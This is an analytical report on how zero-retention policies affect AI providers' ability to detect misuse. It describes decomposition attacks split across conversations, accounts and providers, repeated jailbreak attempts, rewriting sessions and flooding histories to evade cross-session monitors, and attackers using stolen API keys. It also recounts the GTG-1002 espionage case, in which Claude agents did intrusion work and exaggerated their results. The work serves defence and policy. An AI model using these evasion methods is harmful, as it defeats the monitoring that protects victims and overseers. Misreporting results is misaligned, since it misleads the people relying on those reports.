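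Adjusting the threshold does not necessarily solve the problem either. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three trained detectors. No threshold kept the F1 score, an accuracy measure that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections.

Shire and Kim also tested whether extra training examples would help. Adding harmless examples that resembled attacks almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but left most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections. A provider that uses synthetic data for both training and testing could therefore conclude that it has fixed a problem its customers still have. Shire and Kim did not test training examples that matched the public prompts, so their results don't show that training on real customer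 text would work better.

Traffic from customers who allow retention is more realistic, and a provider could look for a consenting hospital to represent hospitals that don't allow it. But the provider would need enough consenting customers to cover very different kinds of work. Customers can also volunteer examples, but they are much more likely to send false alarms, which interrupt their work, than missed attacks, which they may never notice. A provider that relied on these examples would tend to make its classifier more permissive without knowing how much misuse it had let through.

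### Anthropic's case for keeping text

Anthropic said in June 2026 that retained data would help it detect attacks spread across many requests, defend against new jailbreaks, and reduce false positives. In its September announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it added that a person reviewing a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives.

Neither announcement gives a figure for how many errors Anthropic has corrected or jailbreaks it has uncovered using retained text. The company's retention policy for these models doesn't either, though it refers customers to a white paper for more about the threats. Anthropic reduced unnecessary blocking, with improvements of 85% and 60%, but it doesn't attribute either one to retention.

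False positives are a weaker reason than jailbreaks to keep all traffic. Every false positive is a flagged request, and Anthropic could already keep those under Legacy ZDR. Keeping unflagged traffic too adds some context and examples of ordinary work. A successful new jailbreak may never trigger a flag, so Anthropic can find it in old traffic only if it also keeps the text that its classifiers let through.

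## Which kinds of misuse cannot be seen in a single request?

Some misuse would get past even a classifier that judged every request perfectly, because no single request contains the evidence. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, treat a stateless defense as a rule whose only input is the current query:

decision = f(request)

where *f* can be any rule at all, from a list of forbidden words to a large language model.

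Suppose a provider receives a thousand requests on Monday from a thousand strangers. On Tuesday it receives the same requests and gives the same answers, but all the requests come from one attacker who is collecting the answers. The classifier gets the same inputs on both days, so it makes the same decisions or, if it involves some randomness, has the same chance of blocking each request. Even a more accurate classifier could stop the attacker only by also blocking the strangers.

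This limit applies only to misuse spread across separate conversations, because each request includes the conversation so far. A classifier can still flag a request that is harmful on its own, no matter who sent it. The provider could also tell the classifier which customer is asking and apply a stricter threshold to new customers, but the classifier wouldn't have access to that customer's earlier conversations.

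In its August post, OpenAI gives several examples of risks that build up over many interactions, including people who repeatedly probe its safeguards and people who disguise threats as routine research. Probing sets off flags, so a count of flags per account could reveal it. But someone who disguises every step may set off none, and the provider then has to compare the contents of the requests. Zero retention hinders this comparison far more than it hinders counting, because a count contains no customer text (a later section covers counters).

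### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a jailbreak has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier stops 99.9% of attempts, someone who tries 10 times has about a 1% chance of getting through at least once. That chance rises to 9.5% with 100 attempts and 63% with 1,000. The testers who attacked Anthropic's final system made about 114 attempts an hour, and at that pace 1,000 attempts would take about nine hours.

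If the provider counts attempts and stops the account after ten, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to 1%. To get the same result from a better classifier, the provider would have to reduce the chance per attempt a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

The 63% figure assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is a simplification. Slight variations on a hopeless prompt tend to fail together, so the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds may be much lower. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, simulated attackers who could see only whether each request was allowed or blocked. Attackers who always presented their requests the same way had a median success rate of 47.2%, while those who used a standard learning algorithm to choose among presentations reached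 99.4%.

The 1% figure also holds only if the provider notices every failed attempt. If the model refuses half of them without triggering a flag, the attacker can make about 20 attempts before reaching ten flags, and the chance of success is 2%. More seriously, someone with a hundred accounts can make ten attempts from each, which brings the chance back to 63%. This would be harder with zero-retention accounts, because the provider has to approve each organization.

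Honest customers collect flags too. The customer in the first section, who gets a thousand false flags a day, would reach ten in about 15 minutes. A provider can adjust the limit for volume, but comparing the flagged requests with each other helps show whether they come from one person trying variations on a prompt.

Comparing the text of requests can also link accounts that a count would treat as unrelated. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), six testers spent two months attacking a monitor that compares requests across accounts. They made over 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They often reused variants of the same jailbreak after switching IDs, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions. Material from earlier in the same conversation also increased flagging at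 first, but the effect soon leveled off.

### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse that might not trigger any flags, according to Axios. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator might well ask all of these questions in an ordinary week. Reading them together would give a provider a reason to look more closely, but not proof of an attack.

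In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful goal into parts, none of which achieves the goal alone, and combines the answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) offers an explanation of why this is often possible. A capability such as deleting files is neutral until somebody fills in concrete values, such as the names of another company's servers. Its method splits a task so that no part contains both the capability and the values that make it harmful. The method divided 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six parts each.

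Splitting a task takes effort, so it matters whether the attacker gains anything. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this with an attacker who has access to two models. One is weak but has no safeguards, and the other is strong but refuses harmful questions. The weak model splits the question, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model assembles a final answer. The benefit to the attacker, which they call uplift, is

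uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

A test of uplift needs questions that the weak model can't answer and the strong model refuses to answer. Most existing test questions fail one of these conditions. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the attacker split the questions, accuracy rose to 45.3%, and an improved splitting method raised it to 50.6%. The weak model alone scored close to random guessing, so some of the correct answers were probably luck.

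GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so a provider that counted refusals could have noticed this attack. In many real attempts to split a task, most parts probably look harmless but a few attract attention, so counting refusals may catch careless attackers even if it misses careful ones.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested whether attackers benefit from using separate conversations. It split two tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device, into parts and delivered the same parts to nine models in three ways. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were successive turns in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new agent in a separate session. Refusals also caused fewer of the failures when the sessions were separate.

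The increase from 26% to 37.4% roughly measures what an attacker gains by starting a new conversation for each part. The gain varied a lot between the nine models, and splitting made little difference for two of them. Isak and Dressman counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist, a cutoff they acknowledge is a convention. The experiment measured whether agents would do the work, not whether a provider's classifiers would flag it.

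### What a classifier can catch within one conversation

Much of the research on "stateful" defenses tests memory within a single conversation, which remains available under zero retention as long as the client resends the earlier turns. The best-known example is *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), which introduced DecomposedHarm, a collection of tasks split into parts. That paper's monitor, as *TwinGate* describes it, follows a user's requests through one continuous session.

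*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reused this collection. The researchers took 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests and had a language model write the agent's replies and the output of its tools. The harmful sequences had three to 13 parts. The researchers compared monitors allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations, while one that also read everything before it caught 95.6%.

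This suggests that a classifier can recognize most split tasks when the attacker keeps them in one conversation, which is encouraging for zero retention. However, a false-positive rate of 10% is over a hundred times the refusal rates that Anthropic measured on live traffic. A provider would need a much higher threshold for flagging requests, so it would catch fewer attacks.

The monitors were also poor at judging when a conversation became harmful. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the moment it achieved the attacker's goal. The monitor that read the whole conversation met this standard in 16.6% of harmful conversations, and the best monitor in 49.5%. Monitors lost credit almost entirely by flagging too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Some of this is an effect of the scoring, because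 the monitor that read the whole conversation often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which is arguably the best moment to block it.

An attacker can, however, split a task across several conversations. In a 2026 experiment by Brown and colleagues, a weaker model acted as coordinator, gave each part of a hacking exercise to a separate agent under a different account, and described the part as ordinary engineering work. The weaker model solved none of the exercises by itself but solved 37% to 40% of them this way. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught the attack only about 20% of the time when it used separate accounts, but caught another version that kept all the parts in one conversation almost every time.

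### Memory across conversations

Several research groups have built systems that compare separate conversations, and their results give some idea of what a provider loses under zero retention.

Brown and colleagues' 2025 system scores every prompt and saves up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones in a buffer. A language model then checks whether the saved prompts look like misuse when read together. The researchers first tried keeping only each user's latest prompts, but an attacker could defeat that by sending harmless questions until the revealing ones dropped out.

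Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components of each attack in advance. After each session, a language model reads the answers the user received and marks which components they contain. If a user gets one component in March and another in April, both stay marked. Repeating a request adds no new marks. The system flags the user once the checklist has enough marked components of any one attack.

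Brown and colleagues (2026) describe a system that works across accounts. It converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together. Most requests never reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

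TwinGate also compares all traffic, but uses no account information. It uses an embedding model trained to place parts of the same harmful project close together, even if one part is about wiring and another about insurance. A second, unmodified embedding model helps keep the system from flagging harmless requests that merely share a topic.

The table compares results with and without memory. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

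| Test | What the memory covers | Without memory | With memory | Available under zero retention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | One conversation | 78.4% of attacks caught | 95.6% caught | Yes, if the client resends the conversation |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | One user's conversations | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.86 | No |
| Isak and Dressman | One user's conversations | 44.6% caught | 75.0% caught | Not from stored text |
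| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Many accounts | 55% caught | 65.8% caught | No |
| *TwinGate* | All traffic, without identities | Not comparable | Over 76% caught | No |

Memory helped in every comparison, but the rows use different attacks and error limits, so they can't be ranked against each other. The 2025 result also depended heavily on which model read the buffer. Llama-3-70B improved from 0.71 to 0.86, while a smaller classifier trained on examples of the attack improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

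In Isak and Dressman's test, the detector that judged each session separately was right 96.2% of the time when it flagged something, but it missed more than half of the attacks. Magnet caught many of those missed attacks. However, Magnet can find only attacks whose components experts have already listed. Its list covered the kinds of attack in the test, but a new kind might leave no marks. Magnet stores marks rather than text, which matters for whether a provider can do this kind of monitoring without holding content, a question discussed in a later section.

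The 2026 comparison comes closest to live traffic, but its harmless conversations outnumbered the attacks by only 100 to one, compared with about 100,000 to one in the previous section's example. The system wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations, so at the higher ratio nearly all of its flags would be false. Brown and colleagues say the advantage of memory narrows but persists as harmless traffic grows very large.

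The monitor without memory does much better in the table than the 20% it scored in the earlier experiment, probably because the table counts a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any request in it. This gives the monitor many chances to catch each campaign. But an attacker who loses one account out of ten might carry on with the others.

Attackers can also rewrite their requests to evade these systems. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports that after a separate model rewrote the sessions, two detectors based on language models missed roughly half of the attacks they had caught before. The rewriting model and the model it was meant to fool both came from Anthropic, so the result may not hold for other combinations.

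### Slow campaigns

An attacker can also spread the parts of a task over time and surround them with ordinary work. Research is mixed on how much the ordinary work affects detection. In Isak and Dressman's test, adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 test, mixing in harmless prompts caused many more false alarms, even for the system with a buffer. The two tests used different attacks and different ways of choosing what to keep, and neither ran over real weeks or months.

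Attackers may evade detection better by flooding their history with suspicious material than by hiding among harmless material. Isak and Dressman tested a detector that keeps only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history. When they added 25 copies of one attack session, the copies crowded out other parts of the attack, and the share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43%. Magnet's share fell less, from 73% to 66%, because a repeated component takes up no extra space on its list.

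Ordinary retention offers limited protection against a patient attacker. Suppose someone splits a task into six parts and sends one every two weeks. A 30-day log never holds more than three of them. A monitor that reads the log could still catch the task if three parts are enough to reveal it. Otherwise, the provider needs a record that lasts longer than the text, such as Magnet's marks. Keeping text for a month mainly helps against attackers who work quickly, as most of them may well do.

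### When a full log is not enough

Sun, Zhao and colleagues show that the argument about Monday and Tuesday also applies to a provider that retains all its data. Suppose three accounts each request a different piece of code. The accounts could belong to one person, who combines the pieces on their own computer, or to three programmers who have never met. If the requests, accounts and times are the same in both cases, the provider's log is also the same, and no monitor can use it to tell which case occurred, even by reading all of it. Embeddings, summaries and risk scores don't help, because they are all computed from the same log.

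The provider can still block pieces of code that an attacker would need, but honest programmers pay for it. Suppose that for every attacker who asks for a certain piece, ten honest people ask for it too. The provider can't tell which of the 11 requests is the attacker's. To stop the attacker half the time, it has to block half of all the requests, including five honest ones. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that, if honest and attacking requests look equally new to the provider and nobody retries, the lowest success rate a defense can force on attackers is

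1 − B/D

where *B* is the number of honest requests that the provider is willing to block and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. To stop a task most cheaply, the provider blocks whichever necessary part the fewest honest people ask for.

They built a benchmark of 91 harmful programming tasks that require 365 different parts, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. Here *D* is 1,998, or 17.5% of the harmless requests. If the provider will block only 1% of the harmless requests, or about 114, attackers still succeed about 94% of the time against even a perfect defense.

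Real defenses did worse when Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies, including versions of TwinGate and of the clustering system. Under their limits, a policy could block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the defenses, the policies that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

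TwinGate did much worse in the later test than in its original one, even though the same researcher led both papers. In the original test, it caught over 76% of harmful projects while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In the later test, it blocked nothing at the threshold chosen for it, and other settings that met the 1% limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. This is probably because the later test included many honest people asking for exactly what the attackers needed, and a benchmark without such requests can make a defense look far better than it is.

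Some of the assumptions favor the attacker. Attackers could open unlimited new accounts, and the tasks were synthetic. An ideal defense could stop every attack while blocking only 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same parts when honest programmers kept using the same recognizable accounts and attackers always used new ones, provided that attackers could not retry. With the share of blocked requests held to 1%, the attackers' success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

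The burden of protection may also be more acceptable than 17.5% suggests, because that figure covers only requests for the parts attackers need. If one request in a thousand asks for such a part, the provider would block less than 0.02% of all its traffic. This approach requires no memory, so a provider could use it under zero retention if its classifier could recognize the parts. Anthropic took a similar but much broader approach when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. However, the same few people bear the whole burden, and they are often the experts who most need the model.

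### Work split across several providers

Even a full log can't show who combines the answers, and it may not contain every part of the task. An attacker can send two parts of a six-part task to each of three providers, and none of them will have the other four parts in its records. The attacker can also do the easy parts on their own computer with an open model, as Brown and colleagues' simulated attackers did. Isak and Dressman suggest, but did not test, that sending each part to the model least likely to refuse it would probably make the attack stronger.

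Retention can't be relied on to stop a careful attacker, who can split a task across several providers so that no single provider's logs show all of it. But it can still make misuse harder. The attacker has to find several suitable models, open an account with each provider and keep track of the parts. If the providers keep no text, opening a new conversation with the same provider may be enough.

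Splitting a task also has drawbacks for the attacker. The hard parts still need a strong model, and only a few companies sell the strongest ones, so the attacker can't spread those parts across many companies. Agents that receive only a fragment of a task also lack context. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 experiment, splitting reduced accuracy on questions that the strong model would have answered directly. Many attackers will probably accept some risk of detection to avoid this extra work. People also often seem to be careless, since the testers kept reusing their jailbreaks under new IDs.

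Customers who qualify for zero retention also differ from the attackers in most of these experiments. Someone with dozens of throwaway accounts is likely to be on ordinary terms, where logs are kept. Misuse under zero retention is more likely to come from inside a legitimate customer's account. The parts of a split task may then all pass through that one account, where a per-account memory would have a better chance of connecting them.

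That works best when few people share the account. If a provider sees all the users of an app as one account, it may combine harmless requests from many strangers into what looks like an attack. A checklist like Magnet's could fill up within days without anyone having done anything wrong. A customer that keeps its own records is better placed to run this kind of check.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often attackers split their work across conversations, accounts or providers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues point out that public collections of AI conversations don't reveal which accounts belong together or who shares answers outside the service. The experiments can therefore show that these attacks work and that memory catches some of them, but they can't show how much real misuse goes unnoticed without memory.

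## Which account-level investigations need stored data?

Once a provider suspects an account, it has to find out what the account's users were doing, which other accounts they control and whom they have harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators for this and publish some of their cases. The cases suggest that a provider can link and ban accounts mostly with records it keeps even under zero retention. It usually needs the text of the users' conversations to learn what they did and to whom.

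### The steps of an investigation

An investigation begins with a lead, which may come from a classifier, a strange pattern in an account's traffic, or someone outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a pro-Russian influence operation in Africa that the company began investigating after a lead from Meta. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that Anthropic found through a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization.

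A provider can receive a tip without stored data, but it may need stored text to investigate it. If the tip contains only an article from a fake news site, the provider can find the account that produced the article only by searching stored outputs for the same wording. If the tip includes an email or IP address, account records may be enough.

The investigators then read the account's history, look for other accounts run by the same people, and judge whether those people meant harm. They also estimate the damage, warn victims, ban the accounts, and share indicators with other companies and the authorities. Indicators are traces, such as IP addresses and website names, that help others recognize the same group.

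| Step | Content | Classifier scores | Account, payment and network records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lead | Needed to follow up a tip that consists only of text | Enough if the misuse triggers flags | Enough if the volume or timing is unusual |
| Reading the account's history | Needed | Show when flags occurred and in which category | Show when and how heavily people used the account |
| Finding linked accounts | Helps when accounts reuse prompts | Weak evidence | Often enough |
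| Judging intent | Usually needed | Suggestive at best | Occasionally enough, if they identify the user |
| Measuring the damage | Needed to identify targets and stolen data | Not enough | Show only how much people used the model |
| Warning victims | Needed to identify people outside the account | Not enough | Enough to warn the owner of a stolen account |
| Banning | Helps avoid mistakes | Can be enough | Can be enough |
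| Sharing indicators | Needed for attackers' websites, tools and methods | Little use | Enough for IP and email addresses |

The companies rarely say which data they used for each step, so the table is an inference from the evidence they describe. It also assumes that the provider keeps network records, such as IP addresses, along with its account and billing records.

Keeping banned users out probably depends more on account records, such as payment methods and network addresses, than on text, because a newly registered account has no text to compare with the old one. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts tied to a scam campaign in Cambodia and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

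### Anthropic's GTG-1002 espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, but Anthropic doesn't say how many it banned or what retention terms they had.

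The attackers' software split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The trigger could have been accumulated classifier flags, an unusual volume of requests, or a pattern in the stored text.

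Some of the findings could have come from usage records. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help, based on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. It also sent Claude far more data than it got back as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analyzing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read. A provider could see much of this from the request times and token counts it needs for billing, but not from any single request.

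The list of targets must have come mostly from the text. One request might name the organization under attack, but the attackers' software kept a separate working context for each target, so counting about 30 targets required reading many requests. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to help analyze what the company calls "enormous amounts of data", which suggests that they had a lot of stored text.

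A single request may still have contained more than the attackers intended. Claude recorded in files the services it had discovered, the credentials it had stolen and the progress of each attack, so the attackers could resume later or hand the work to someone else. When an agent reads such a file, the contents become part of its next request. An inline classifier could therefore have checked much of the history of an attack on one organization, though Anthropic doesn't report that this happened.

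Measuring the damage was harder because Claude often exaggerated its results. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anyone who relied on a single message announcing a successful break-in would have counted too many break-ins. To confirm one, investigators would have to compare the claim with later commands and their output, or ask the victim.

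Without stored text, Anthropic could probably have noticed the extraordinary volume and banned the accounts. It would have struggled to warn the organizations under attack, since usage records don't include their names. Banning the accounts also wouldn't remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, so a warning might have mattered more to the victims than the ban.

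### Model copying through 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. On February 23, 2026, it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the evidence against each company.

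| Company | Exchanges | Evidence linking the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The average account had only about 670 exchanges, so counting requests per account might not have revealed much. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, the network replaced it with another.

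The prompts also looked harmless. In an example Anthropic wrote to resemble them, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many honest customers might do. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Recognizing these variations required comparing content across accounts, or at least something computed from it. Linking the accounts relied much more on other records. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a synchronized pattern. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and other companies had sometimes seen the same users on their own services. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, a shift that a provider could see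 in its billing records.

A provider with zero-retention customers could therefore probably find and ban much of such a network, but it would have more trouble establishing what the network was collecting. Anthropic needed the text to find that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to produce versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Losing the text would still have done less harm than in the espionage case, because there were no hacked companies to identify and warn.

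Anthropic has not published the metadata and competes with the companies it accuses. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers. This supports the general accusation, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

### Influence operations and scams on ChatGPT

OpenAI's February 2026 report mostly concerns ChatGPT accounts, and consumer ChatGPT plans have never had zero retention. Its cases still show how much investigators learn from the text of conversations.

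In one case, OpenAI linked a single account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found a hashtag from the report on several websites.

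Investigators had to connect two requests made about two weeks apart to discover that the user had carried out the plan ChatGPT refused. But individual status reports also contained a lot of information, including claims about other operations and their tactics. Those findings mainly required time to read the reports and search the internet for matching activity. An inline classifier might have flagged a report, but it couldn't have done that research before the answer finished.

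In another case, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that were running a romance scam from Cambodia. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim and the amount they hoped to extract. OpenAI estimates that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed, and it couldn't verify their claims. Account records alone would not have indicated how many victims there were. OpenAI doesn't describe the API customer's retention terms.

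OpenAI also used exact wording to trace posts on other websites. A user connected to a pro-Russian network had asked for seven short posts in one request, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The investigators needed text from only that one request, but OpenAI had to have a copy of it to search for the posts.

A later report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), describes accounts whose users asked about protests, school bullying, crowds in Shanghai and traffic enforcement. A single question about traffic would reveal very little, but the language of the questions together suggested to OpenAI that the users had ties to China's public security system. The company couldn't establish which institution they worked for.

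In October, OpenAI banned an undisclosed number of accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America that had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that this attempt to save work helped get them caught, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Someone who read only their reports could therefore have greatly overestimated what the operation achieved.

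### The argument from customer vetting

Providers approve zero-retention customers in advance, so most of the people in these cases would probably have had trouble getting such a contract. Anthropic also screens customers for its newer monitoring system, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that completing the application form does not guarantee access. An approved bank or hospital has a known address, a contract it could lose and employees it can discipline.

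If vetting works, zero retention prevents few investigations, because there is little misuse among these customers. But vetting would also make the remaining cases easier to dismiss. Suppose it makes misuse a hundred times rarer than in the earlier example, where one request in 100,000 was harmful. With the same classifier, only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct, so a provider that couldn't read the text would have good reason to treat any flag from such a customer as a mistake.

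Vetting also sometimes fails. In the distillation case, Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programs for education, security research and startups, and it tightened verification for all of these programs. The programs differ from zero-retention approval, but their exploitation suggests that determined applicants can get past some checks.

Real companies can also behave badly. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a digital advertising agency in France, and an election-manipulation service in Malaysia to a technology company in Istanbul. A provider that checked only whether these companies existed and could pay would have approved both. A provider that asked detailed questions about their plans might have rejected them, although the companies could have lied. Anthropic doesn't say that either company had zero retention.

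The larger problem is that a provider approves an organization, but someone else may be sending the requests.

### Stolen credentials

A customer's software identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a secret string sent with each request. Anyone with a copy of the key can send requests as that customer. Companies often expose their keys by accident in public code, mobile apps or chatbots, and criminals search for them systematically. Anthropic says the keys in its cases came from customers' systems and that the attackers did not break into Anthropic's systems.

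In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The attacker built a scanner to find exposed keys and switched between them so the requests blended in with the owners' requests. Anthropic identified 42 targets, including political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and found that the attacker gained internal access to at least 14 of them.

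In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A third attacker tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then used them to continue attacking that company and others. Someone using a stolen key avoids vetting, and their activity appears under the name of a vetted customer.

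Help Net Security writes that requests made with a stolen key "look ordinary one at a time". This is probably true of many of them, but some of these attackers also used Claude to develop ways of breaking into systems, which a cyber classifier might well flag. Even if the provider had kept no text, a series of such flags would look strange on a marketing firm's account, though it might be normal on a security company's. A provider could also notice requests arriving from unfamiliar IP addresses.

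Under zero retention, the provider could then cancel the key and warn its owner, but it would probably not know about the retail chain. With a 30-day log, investigators who caught the theft at the end of those three weeks could have read everything the thief had done. Under Anthropic's Legacy ZDR, they might have had only the flagged requests.

Anthropic doesn't say how often thieves misuse its customers' keys. Its September report explicitly covers notable cases rather than typical ones, so it can't be used to estimate a rate. Neither can the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for violating its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, especially since the sensible response to a stolen key is often to replace it, not to ban its owner. There is also no evidence of how many of the stolen keys, if any, belonged to customers with zero retention.

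### Insiders and unseen users

An employee who misuses a company's account is even harder to recognize from records, because they have a valid login, work from the usual network and may need to ask sensitive questions for their job. Anthropic says large companies have long monitored their staff for this kind of risk and now want help extending that monitoring to AI agents. Anthropic doesn't say how often it has seen insiders misuse Claude, and none of the cases above clearly involves an employee acting against an honest employer.

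Products built on AI models create another gap, because the provider may see all of an app's users as a single account. The provider can vet the company, but learns little from that about someone who has just signed up for the company's app.

The resellers in the distillation case are an extreme example because they deliberately hid thousands of users behind fraudulent accounts, but an honest app can hide its users just as well without meaning to. Anonymous user IDs, like those in Microsoft's tool, would let the provider count flags for each person, but the provider would still need help from the company running the app to identify anyone.

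Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure for how much misuse comes through the end users of approved customers. The argument from vetting may be correct for most zero-retention traffic, but no published evidence lets anyone check. The three exceptions matter more for some customers than for others. A hospital that lets only its doctors use a model has no anonymous users, although someone could still steal its key. A company that sells a public chatbot on zero-retention terms has anonymous users and could also have its key stolen.

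### What the customer's own logs can supply

A customer that keeps its own logs can supply much of the information the provider lacks. It may have the full text of each exchange, and it can usually match a request to an employee, a device or a user of its app. It also has information that no provider would store. The GTG-1002 attackers said they were testing clients' defenses, and Anthropic had no easy way to check. A genuine security company can look up whether it has a contract with the target and which systems the contract allows it to test.

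OpenAI says customers of its new monitoring service, which a later section covers, can share relevant information to support an investigation into verified abuse or to appeal. But sharing is voluntary, and a company that learns its employee has attacked another business might say nothing on its lawyers' advice. An insider with the right access could also delete the logs.

Stolen keys create a more basic problem, because a thief with a copied key can send requests directly to the provider. Many companies record requests only as they pass through their own software, so their logs would contain none of the thief's direct requests.

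Suppose a hospital logged 40,000 requests last week, but the provider billed it for 52,000. The extra requests could have come from a programmer who bypassed the hospital's usual software, or from a thief using the hospital's keys. The provider's records could show when the extra requests began and where they came from, and the hospital could replace its keys the same day. But if the provider had stored no text, only the sender would have a copy of those 12,000 requests, so the hospital and the provider couldn't read them to work out whom to warn.

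The customer also can't link its case to other customers' cases. Each owner of a key stolen by the hacktivist who switched between them would have seen a modest increase in traffic. Only the provider could see that keys from several companies were being used from the same network address, and it could see this without reading any prompts. If the attacker changed addresses too, the provider might need to compare the text of the prompts, which would be spread across the logs of companies that had no reason to contact one another.

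Shared indicators help a little. Anthropic's September report lists network addresses and websites that some of the attackers used, and a customer can search its own records for them. This works only for attackers someone has already caught, so it can't help the customer recognize a new group that is also using three other companies' keys.

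## Can a provider look across requests without holding the text?

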